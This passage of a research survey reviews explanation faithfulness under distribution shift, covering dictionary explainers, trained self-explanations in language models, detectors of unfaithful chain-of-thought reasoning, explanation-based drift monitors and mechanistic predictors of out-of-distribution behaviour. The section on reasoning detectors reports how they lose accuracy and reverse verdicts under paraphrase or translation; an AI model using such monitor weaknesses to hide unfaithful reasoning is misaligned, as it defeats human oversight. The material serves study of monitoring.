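(γ_OOD/2) × Δ² ≤ extra energy missed ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) × Δ²

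where γ_OOD is the corresponding difference for M_OOD, and λ₁ and λ_d are its largest and smallest eigenvalues.

In a two-dimensional example, the average squared activation on familiar text is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and a dictionary with one direction uses the first axis. A shift then swaps the two values, which changes the second moment by √18, or about 4.24. Since γ_ID is 3, the gap can be at most 2.83, and it is actually √2, or about 1.41. The dictionary now misses an energy of 4, while the best direction would miss only 1. Both sides of the second bound equal the difference, 3.

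Lim and colleagues gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution of a small artificial network. The gap and the reconstruction error both grew, and the gap's correlation with the change in the second moment was 0.993.

However, the bound covers only lost activation energy, and a direction with little energy can still determine the output, so causal faithfulness needs its own test. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important features and divided the resulting drop in the target word's score by the drop from removing all features. A ratio above 1 means that removing the 32 features reduced the score more than removing all of them, which can happen when the other features lower the score.

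Their remedy, the *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* (GAE), changes only the dictionary, so the same features still switch on for the same text. It rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of the shifted activations, then usually refits it to about 2,000 unlabelled examples. The table shows the effect of removing 32 transcoder features in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B.

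| Text | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, GAE | Pythia, original | Pythia, GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, held out | 1.011 | 1.109 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Newer web pages | 1.017 | 1.494 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Prompts that induce false statements | 0.737 | 0.963 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

GAE raised the score on every kind of text, and more on shifted text than on familiar text. But the original transcoders already scored higher on shifted text in five of six cases. On this measure, the loss of faithfulness that GAE is meant to repair appeared only for GPT-2 on the prompts that induce false statements. The experiment also had no control with randomly chosen features, so the results don't show whether the language models react more strongly to removing any features on shifted text.

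The gap is a poor guide to causal faithfulness. On the same prompts, rotating GPT-2's transcoder dictionary without refitting it reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but also lowered the removal score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotating left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Doing both raised the score to 0.96.

Even the premise of the bound is doubtful for SAEs. The gap can be at most 11.31 in these experiments, and the mismatch between GPT-2's SAE and the activations was already 9.76 on familiar text. The mismatch rose only to about 11 on filings and on the prompts. Pythia's SAE also reconstructed activations about as well after a shift as before. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.025 on familiar text and by 0.017 to 0.025 on shifted text. GAE raised the removal score only from 0.789 to 0.794 in Llama-3.1-8B, the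 largest model tested.

An explainer can be faithful to a model and still behave differently from it after a shift. *Faithful to What?* (2025) used districts in the middle 80% of incomes to train a linear model to imitate a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The linear model had larger errors than the network in those districts and in the poorest ones, but smaller errors in the richest tenth. How closely an explainer matches a network on familiar data therefore doesn't determine which will predict better on unfamiliar data.

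### Reasons that language models write

A language model that classifies text can also name the words it relied on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training can make these explanations more faithful, and whether the improvement carries over to tasks outside the training. They used two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and three tasks: classifying the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and classifying news headlines by topic.

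The models explained their predictions by listing the most important word, by rewriting the text with that word blanked out, or by changing a word to reverse the prediction. An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the prediction. To create training examples, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn and found the one whose removal reduced the model's confidence most.

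After this training, the share of the larger model's one-word lists that were faithful rose from 14.0% to 25.5% on tweets. The share also rose on tasks the model had not trained on, by 7.2 percentage points for sentence pairs and 4.4 for news topics. Training on the other two styles improved faithfulness on other tasks much less reliably. The skill transfers to some extent, but faithfulness started low, and most explanations still fail the test.

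Accuracy did not always rise with faithfulness. On tweets, training on lists also raised the larger model's accuracy, from 71.2% to 78.8%. Doi and colleagues' table shows large drops in accuracy on the other two tasks, although they report no significant drop. When the larger model trained on lists for news topics, its faithfulness score rose from 0.185 to 0.281, but its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. Training it on the correct topics instead raised accuracy to 90.5% and lowered faithfulness to 0.099. On sentence pairs, training on lists raised faithfulness from 0.177 to 0.299 and lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 65.3%.

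The metric may account for part of this. Almost any edit will change a prediction made with very low confidence, while few edits will change one made with very high confidence, so a model damaged by training could look more faithful. Measuring how often blanking out a random word changes the prediction would show how much of the gain is real.

Other systems detect whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer produced that answer. These detectors are also classifiers, so they can fail under shift even if the model's reasoning is as faithful as before. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on about 15,000 pieces of reasoning derived from 750 questions. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

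| What the detector uses | Familiar data | New kind of question | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Effect of editing the reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hidden activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Behaviour and activations combined | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Steadiness of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
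| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

In the hardest test, the five existing detectors lost between 0.17 and 0.29 AUC. The detector that did best on familiar data, which edits the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, did worst on new kinds of question. SIFT tracks how the model's activations change as the model generates text, and its training penalises rules that work only under some conditions. It lost 0.10, but it had the lowest AUC on familiar data and gives no verdict on 51% of cases. When Mohammad and colleagues set SIFT and a combination of four ordinary detectors to judge 70% of cases each, the difference between them was not significant.

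They also paraphrased the reasoning, translated it or changed it in other ways that should not affect its faithfulness. The existing detectors reversed their verdicts in 25% to 31% of cases. Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of this instability to random variation between training runs, but their figures show this for only the attention-based detector. For the other four existing detectors, random variation accounts for about 30%, and the changes to the reasoning account for the rest.

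Detectors of unfaithful reasoning can also make faithfulness appear to fall when only accuracy has. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) evaluated detectors separately on right and wrong answers and found that metric-based scores largely detect whether the answer is correct. Language models prompted to act as judges did better overall, but they too were less reliable on wrong answers. A shift that causes more errors would therefore lower such a detector's faithfulness scores, even if the connection between reasoning and answer had not changed. Comparing scores for right and wrong answers separately, before and after the shift, would avoid this confusion.

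## Monitoring studies: do explanations change before accuracy falls?

Once a classifier is in use, it may take a long time to find out whether it is still accurate. A bank, for example, can wait years to learn which borrowers default. Attributions need no labels, so the bank could compute them for each new application and look for changes. These attributions would be useful as a warning only if they changed before accuracy fell and stayed the same when nothing was wrong.

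### How an explanation-shift detector works

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, describe a detector for tabular data:

1. Compute SHAP values for validation data, which come from the same source as the training data.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new data.
3. Train a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell the two sets of SHAP values apart.
4. Measure its AUC on SHAP values it hasn't seen. A value near 0.5 means that the explanations look alike, and a higher value indicates an *explanation shift*.

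ERI-D compares only average explanations, but this detector can also detect other differences between the two sets. The second classifier's weights show which features' attributions have changed.

Suppose a loan model's score is 2 × income + 0 × age, with income in tens of thousands of dollars. In a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its training average. If average income is 3, an applicant with an income of 3.5 gets a SHAP value of 1 for income and 0 for age. Now suppose the average age of applicants rises from 40 to 60 while incomes stay the same. A monitor on the inputs would raise an alarm, but the SHAP values for age are still 0, so the explanation-shift detector's AUC stays near 0.5.

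Mougan and colleagues found the same pattern when they shifted a feature that was irrelevant to the target. The input distribution changed, but the predictions and explanations did not. Monitoring explanations therefore avoids alarms about irrelevant features, but stable explanations don't guarantee accuracy. If older applicants default more often than younger ones with the same income, the loan model will make more mistakes without its explanations changing.

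### Detected shifts and accuracy

The detector can also catch changes that don't show up in any single feature. In one experiment, the target was the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the SHAP values did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). Each SHAP value is about half the product, so its average rose from 0 to about 0.1. The average prediction also rose, however, so an output monitor could have caught this shift too.

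Mougan and colleagues measured how closely several monitors tracked the size of a shift. In the first test, they gradually increased the correlation between two features. In the second, they gradually added people from an ethnic group that was missing from an income classifier's training data. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's score and the size of the shift.

| Monitor | Changing correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
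|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, tested one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Explanation shift did well in both tests, but comparing predictions did almost as well. The second classifier may have done poorly on inputs because it was a logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation if the average of each feature stays the same.

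Mougan and colleagues gave an example of a change that monitoring a model's outputs can miss. Their model adds two features. In training, the first ranged from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new data, the two features swapped ranges. The predictions had the same distribution as before, but the average SHAP value rose from 0 to +1 for the first feature and fell from 0 to −1 for the second. The model was just as accurate as before because the true target was still the sum of the two features.

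An explanation shift can therefore occur without any loss of accuracy. The two-feature example shows this as well. When the shortcut reverses, model A's SHAP values change from (1, 3) and (−1, −3) to (1, −3) and (−1, 3), and model B's change in the corresponding way. A flexible detector would reach an AUC of 1 for both models, although A is now always wrong and B always right. (A logistic regression would miss both changes, because the averages stay at zero.)

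Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of performance, but it can help with diagnosis. They trained an income classifier on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from other places. The explanations changed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of the "place of birth" feature.

### What a useful alarm must show

Many shifts do little or no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured the accuracy of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, under a range of shifts. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on one data set and rose by 9.5 on another. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy drops by more than sampling error would easily explain. With 1,280 test inputs and a 5% error rate, the threshold is √(ln 20 / 1280), or about 4.8 points, and an alarm about a smaller drop counts as false.

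A study of an explanation alarm should therefore report three results:

- *Lead time*, which is the time of the failure minus the time of the alarm. A negative value means that the alarm came too late.
- *False-alarm rate*, measured on data with no shift and on data with a harmless one.
- *Gain over simpler monitors*, such as average confidence, with every monitor set to the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise the most trigger-happy monitor will appear to give the earliest warning.

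Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can be a problem when failures are rare. Suppose 5 weeks in 100 contain a harmful shift, and an alarm catches 90% of harmful weeks but also sounds in 10% of the others. Over 100 weeks, it will give about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false.

Monitors that don't use explanations have already been tested this way. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) paired each shifted stream of data with an unshifted one, and counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on the unshifted stream. It succeeded in 694 of 800 cases, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests for a loss of accuracy without labels and lets the user set the false-alarm rate. On satellite images, it detected every accuracy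 drop of more than 3%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) monitors disagreement between models and is designed not to raise an alarm when a shift is harmless.

### Early warnings on changing graphs

In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) measured lead time directly. They trained networks to classify graphs (nodes joined by edges) and an explainer to score the importance of each edge, then kept both fixed while the graphs changed over 60 time steps.

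The study defined failure by *conformal coverage* instead of accuracy. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. Failure begins when the actual share, called coverage, drops well below 90%. This is a stricter test than accuracy because a network's confidence usually declines before its top answer changes.

The artificial graphs contained two patterns, A and B, and either was enough to identify one of the classes. In most tests, the researchers eroded A first and B later. A network that can use both patterns should stay accurate while A disappears, but its explanations should move from A to B. That change could give an early warning before B erodes too and accuracy falls.

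The first monitor tracks how much importance disappears from the edge types that mattered most at the start. It failed on one kind of drift, so Szandala and Raczkowski added a second, which tracks how importance is divided among the types. The table gives median lead times in steps, from 30 runs per row.

| Change to the graphs | Lead, first monitor | Lead, either monitor | Runs with a positive lead, either monitor |
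|---|---|---|---|
| A's edges become sparser | 9.0 | 14.5 | 87% |
| A's nodes disappear | 13.0 | 13.0 | 93% |
| A's nodes disappear and irrelevant edges appear | 8.0 | 8.0 | 70% |
| A's edges reroute through new nodes | −14.0 | 8.5 | 73% |
| A and B collapse together | −1.0 | 0.0 | 13% |

The combined monitor usually gave a warning when the drift was gradual, but not when both patterns collapsed at once. The first monitor gave no false alarms in 30 runs with a harmless change, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. The combined monitor gave one false alarm in the 10 runs not used to set its threshold.

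The lead depended on whether the network could use B alone. To test this, Szandala and Raczkowski deleted A from the graphs before any drift and measured the remaining accuracy. Among the 18 networks that passed a threshold of 96%, median leads were 14 to 29 steps for the first three kinds of drift. Among the other 12, the median was −3.5 steps. A developer could run this test before deployment but would have to guess which pattern will disappear.

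Some of the signal may also come from the graph instead of the network. When A's nodes disappeared, correcting for the current number of edges of each type reduced the first monitor's lead from 13 to 6.5 steps. The lead also depended on the type of explanation. In a separate test, two continuous attribution methods gave leads of 22 and 24.5 steps, but a method that deletes edges to see whether the prediction changes gave a lead of −7 steps.

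In comparisons with simpler monitors, explanations were more useful than average uncertainty but no better than a basic description of the graphs. Each monitor used the lowest tested threshold that produced no false alarms on the harmless runs. Across all five harmful changes, the combined explanation monitor had a median lead of 5 steps, compared with 8 for a monitor that compares only the number of connections per node. Average uncertainty never gave a lead. The connection monitor also caught every failure caused by denser background edges, which the first explanation monitor missed in all 30 runs.

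Szandala and Raczkowski also tested Bitcoin transaction networks. They first removed well-connected neighbours from each network, then gradually gave illicit transactions the features of legitimate ones. The first monitor raised an alarm a median of 27 steps before performance failed, with no false alarms in 15 unshifted runs. But this lead time depended on when the researchers scheduled each stage, because the alarm responded to the first stage and the harm came with the second. Without the second stage, the same alarm would have been false.

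The same data include a real event, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. None of the label-free monitors gave a warning. With a single threshold for all transactions, coverage of illicit transactions fell from 68% to 8%, while overall coverage rose from 90% to 93%. A developer watching only overall coverage would have missed the failure even with labels.

### Explanations that decline with performance or stay the same

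Explanation quality could also serve as a warning sign. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this in fraud detection with an *isolation forest*, which flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions and ran it unchanged on four later periods.

A separate random forest, trained on fraud labels, showed no significant drop in performance. Ozechi takes this as evidence that the relationship between the features and fraud was stable. But between the first and last periods, the F1 score of the isolation forest, whose explanations the study examined, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%.

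To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five top-ranked features with their training medians and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score. This change fell from 3.49% to 3.17%, a relative decline of about 9%. Feature rankings changed only modestly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods.

Faithfulness gave no advance warning here. It fell by about 3% from each period to the next, while performance dropped most sharply between the second and third. Ozechi acknowledges that detection and faithfulness declined together, so the study does not show explanations failing while the model keeps working. The study also found that explanations from the original forest had only 72% to 77% as much effect on updated forests' scores as new explanations did, so developers should regenerate explanations after each update.

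A 2025 course project report by Stanford students gives a more hopeful example, in which attribution overlap fell below 0.20 before accuracy collapsed. But a fixed threshold of 0.20 would not work everywhere. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's ImageNet tests, the overlap for integrated gradients averaged 0.06 even when the predicted class stayed the same.

Explanations can also stay the same when the data change. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit risk, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996, although some inputs had drifted considerably since training.

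Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, combine explanations with other monitors. Their framework raises an alert if any of these checks finds a problem:

- An estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, which is reliable only if the confidence is well calibrated.
- A test for changes in the joint distribution of the inputs.
- A comparison of the top features according to TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models.
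- A comparison of the top features in two small decision trees that imitate the model, one trained on the original data and the other on the new data.

They mostly created shifts by adding noise or rescaling the inputs. The table shows some of the results.

| Data and model | AUC before → after | TreeSHAP, top three in same position | TreeSHAP, top-five overlap | Small trees, top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
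| Household spending, random forest, noise | 0.870 → 0.870 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Household spending, random forest, rescaling | 0.870 → 0.866 | 33% | 100% | 43% |
| Household spending, boosted trees, rescaling | 0.854 → 0.795 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial data, random forest, noise | 0.947 → 0.846 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Crime rates, random forest, rescaling | 0.902 → 0.811 | 0% | 56% | 11% |

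On the artificial data, the random forest's AUC fell by 0.10 while its top five TreeSHAP features stayed in the same order. In the second row, the order changed but performance hardly did. The small trees changed more often, including in the first row, where performance did not fall.

On COMPAS, a data set for predicting reoffending, a strong shift in age and race reduced accuracy by about four percentage points, but the false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the shift.

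FMMO, which Zafar and colleagues present as a solution to these blind spots, raised an alert in all 22 of their comparisons, including one in which AUC was 0.757 both before and after the shift. They acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms. Running the framework on new samples without any added shift would be a simple first test.

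## Studies of model internals: predicting behaviour on unseen data

Monitors work only after new data arrive. Studies of model internals examine a trained network's components to try to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. These predictions would be most useful for classifiers that have the same in-distribution accuracy but behave differently after a shift.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

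Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created such classifiers deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- The *counting rule* calls a string valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The *nesting rule* also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

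Both rules accept `(())` and reject `((()`, but they disagree about `())(`:

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts the string because the total is 0, but the nesting rule rejects it because the running count falls below 0 at the third bracket.

The OOD test set contained 1,000 strings of this kind. Li and colleagues defined OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a network rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%. The training data give no reason to prefer either rule, so this "accuracy" measures which rule the network learned. All 270 networks had at least 99% ID accuracy. On the OOD strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the rest fell in between.

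Eighteen networks instead accepted the shifted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A test on ID data would therefore not reveal a mechanism that decides the label after the shift.

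### Depth, weight decay and chance

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They trained 15 networks with each combination, varying the starting weights and the order of the training data. Because they set these factors themselves, they could measure the effect of each.

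Depth had a large effect. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks tended to follow it more than three-layer networks did. A single layer can compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets by averaging over the string. Checking the nesting rule seems to require one layer to compute the running difference between them at each position and another to detect negative values, which may be why the one-layer networks didn't learn it.

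Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to count, and two-layer networks more likely to nest. The first-bracket shortcut appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay and in none trained with it. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

Even with every setting fixed, a new random choice of starting weights or data order also changed OOD accuracy, often by 10 points or more and in the most extreme case by over 90. A developer who trains one network and checks only its ID accuracy could therefore end up with either rule.

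### Attention patterns that predict the rule

An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel. Li and colleagues examined the weights from the end-of-string marker, where the network produces its label. A bracket is a *violation* if the running count is negative there, like the third bracket in `())(`. Some heads consistently gave violations more weight than other brackets, and some consistently gave them less. Li and colleagues called a head of either kind *hierarchical* if it did so on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

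Nearly all networks with hierarchical heads had at least one of these types:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always give violations more weight.
- *Sign-matching heads* give violations more weight if the string ends with a negative running count, and give the other brackets more weight if it doesn't.

On `())(`, a violation-detecting head highlights the third bracket and a sign-matching head highlights the other three. In-distribution strings can also contain violations, such as `())(((`, so researchers can look for these heads without out-of-distribution data.

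Among the two-layer and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on in-distribution data rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. The head was not necessary, because 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

Li and colleagues then tested predictions on held-out networks. The table gives the AUC for identifying which networks follow the nesting rule.

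| Predictor | Random networks held out | All networks with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out networks had familiar settings, the settings alone predicted the rule better than the internals did. A third of these networks have one layer and never nest, so depth alone is enough to predict their rule.

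The drop to 0.54 was almost inevitable, because the networks in each held-out group have the same depth and weight decay and differ only in number of heads and random seed. The internals still reached 0.73 to 0.75 within these groups, which is more informative. Depth and weight decay therefore can't fully explain the association between the heads and the rule, and neither can ID accuracy, which was nearly perfect for all the networks. Few of the explanation scores in earlier comparisons passed such a test.

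*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes that claims about model internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and it rates attention as failing all three criteria. The bracket networks are a counterexample on prediction, but they are very small, with at most about 153,000 parameters each.

### Removing the heads

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make networks worse at it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head spread its weight equally over all preceding positions. OOD accuracy fell, as expected, in networks with violation-detecting heads, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types are associated with the nesting rule, but sign-matching heads interfere with it. Accuracy changed in the same directions when they disabled one head at a time or replaced each head's weights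 with their average.

Li and colleagues obtained this ablation result by classifying heads according to their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ID strings instead, as they had for the predictions, disabling either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. This is probably largely because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. The heads that suppress the rule are therefore not quite the same as the heads used to predict it from ID data.

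The ablation lowered ID accuracy by 0.6% on average. Its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.24 across networks, so ablating a network on ID data was a poor way to predict what it relied on after the shift. This makes sense for the bracket task, because a network with flattened attention can still count brackets by averaging over the string, and counting is enough to classify every ID string.

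The same problem could affect ordinary faithfulness tests. If an explanation identified the violation-detecting heads as important, it would score low in an ablation test on ID data, even though OOD accuracy depends on those heads. Li and colleagues therefore treat a negative ablation result as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

They repeated the study with 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and begins with "Does", while one that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. The presence of an attention head that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary predicted which rule a model followed, with an AUC of 0.76. The published precision and recall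 imply that about 76% of the models with such a head mostly followed the correct rule, compared with about 40% of those without one.

Disabling these heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. They neither supported nor suppressed the rule, so the reversal seen with brackets did not recur. Li and colleagues describe that reversal as "not a general result but a proof of existence".

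### Swapping parts of a computation

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that features with a causal role are the most reliable predictors under shift. They worked mainly with the 2024 language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct.

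Their basic tool is the *interchange intervention*, which tests whether part of a network stores a particular quantity. One of their tasks is to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of them. A simple algorithm for this task notes whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. To find where the model stores the position, a researcher can proceed as follows:

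1. Run the model on a *base* input, such as "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to". The answer is Anna, whose name came first.
2. Run it on a *source* input, such as "Carl and Dora were working at the school. Carl decided to give a pen to". The answer is Dora, whose name came second.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of the activations that may store the position with the same part from the source run.
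4. Check the new answer. If that part stores the position, the model should now choose the second name in the base sentence, which is Ben.

The "part" is usually a set of directions in the activations at one layer. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, the new activation is

r_new = r_base + QᵀQ(r_source − r_base)

For example, if the base activation is (5, 1), the source activation is (2, 9) and Q selects the second axis, the new activation is (5, 9). Huang and colleagues trained Q to make the model's answers change as the algorithm predicts. The *intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the change is correct.

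### Predicting whether an answer is right

*Counterfactual simulation* applies the same operation to new inputs. Huang and colleagues take the position signal from the new input (the source), insert it into several base sentences that the model is known to have answered correctly, and measure how often the answers change as the algorithm predicts. If the predictions usually hold, the model probably processed the new input by the same method that worked on familiar ones, so its answer is more likely to be right. Otherwise, it may have reached its answer some other way.

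They compared this with two simpler approaches: the model's confidence in its answer and a correctness probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The study used five tasks, with two shifts each. The model completed sentences, judged whether a price was within a range, named the country a city is in, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and followed an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter. The shifts included typos, reworded prompts and names in Chinese, and were meant to leave each task's solution unchanged. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

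Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on eight of the ten shifts. The table shows one shift per task, with arrows from the AUC on familiar inputs to the AUC on shifted ones. Each entry in the confidence column is for the best of four versions.

| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
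| Repeated name, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| City's country, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The probe was the best method on familiar price questions and Harry Potter passages, but its score fell by about 0.3 on both after the shift. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have chosen the wrong method.

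Part of the advantage comes from which directions in the network the method uses. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the directions that store the relevant quantity (the causal directions) and on the remaining "background" directions. The probe on the causal directions had the higher AUC on seven of the ten shifts. With Chinese names, for instance, its AUC was 0.806, compared with 0.541 for the background probe and 0.997 for the simulation, so the simulation adds something beyond the choice of directions.

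The cities task shows how the methods compare as a shift gets harder. The prompt included two worked examples with cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors about equally well (AUCs of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.739, while that of simulation was still 0.931.

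Better causal explanations generally gave better predictions. On familiar inputs, the AUC tended to rise with intervention accuracy, but this trend stopped once that accuracy was close to 1. Some early-layer signals had a strong causal effect but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these signals easily even when its final answer is wrong. An explanation can therefore correctly locate a real mechanism that is not the step that fails under shift.

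The method also requires people to know the algorithm in advance. Anyone who can write down the algorithm for the price task can check the answer with one line of code, and doesn't need to predict whether the model got it right. The same is true of the repeated-name task, where simulation did best. On exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, not how it works out the law or algebra, and simulation beat confidence by 0.04. The cities task is the most promising case because the mechanism is simple but the answers require knowledge. Simulation is also slower than reading a confidence score, since it runs the model once for every base input.

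### Why the two studies don't conflict

Li and colleagues predict which rule a network follows by comparing it with many others trained on the same task. An attention head can help predict the rule even if it plays no part in it, as long as training tends to produce the two together. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model will answer a particular input correctly. A feature that only tends to appear in good models can't help with that prediction, because the model is the same for every input.

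Huang and colleagues also repeat the causal test on each shifted input, so they don't have to assume that a mechanism found on familiar data still works. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 shows that this assumption can be risky, and researchers have found similar problems with dictionary-based explainers under shift. However, counterfactual simulation can't predict behaviour on a new input until that input arrives, whereas the bracket study needs only ID data.

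The interventions also differ in severity. Flattening all the attention in a network puts it in a state that never occurred in training, much as covering part of an image with a black square creates an input unlike the training images. An interchange intervention is milder because it replaces an internal value with one the model actually produced for another input, though the resulting combination of values may still be unusual.

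Both studies depend on knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues had to know that nesting was a possible rule before they could define a hierarchical head. Their five general attention statistics did not require that knowledge and predicted slightly better, but only after training on networks whose OOD behaviour was already known. A developer with a single pneumonia classifier has no such set of networks, and nobody can write down the correct algorithm for reading an X-ray.

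### Comparing circuits across image domains

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict OOD accuracy for more realistic classifiers. They trained 48 networks on PACS, using four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. They trained each network on three of the benchmark's four image domains and measured its OOD accuracy on the fourth.

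For every class, they extracted a circuit from the network in each training domain. They then compared circuits from different domains:

alignment = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

A network scores well if it uses similar circuits to recognise a dog in photographs and in sketches, but a different circuit to recognise a horse. The score measures a form of explanation stability across domains, corrected for similarity between the circuits for different classes.

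The rank correlation between alignment and OOD accuracy was 0.88. For ID accuracy it was 0.73, and for CKA, a standard measure of similarity between activations, it was 0.58. ID accuracy alone can't account for the result. If a score has a correlation of a with OOD accuracy, and ID accuracy has a smaller correlation of b, the correlation that remains after controlling for ID accuracy is at least

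√((a² − b²) / (1 − b²))

For values of 0.88 and 0.73, this is about 0.72, regardless of how alignment relates to ID accuracy. The practical gain is smaller. On the cartoon domain, the best network was among the top five by alignment and the top seven by ID accuracy.

The training objective seems to account for much of the association. Ordinary training gave low alignment and OOD accuracy, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) gave high values of both. Such a clear separation is surprising because IRM outperformed ordinary training by only 1.0 to 1.5 points in the benchmark results used in the DRE study. But Banerjee and colleagues also report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 among networks trained with the same objective, so the objective probably does not explain all of the association.

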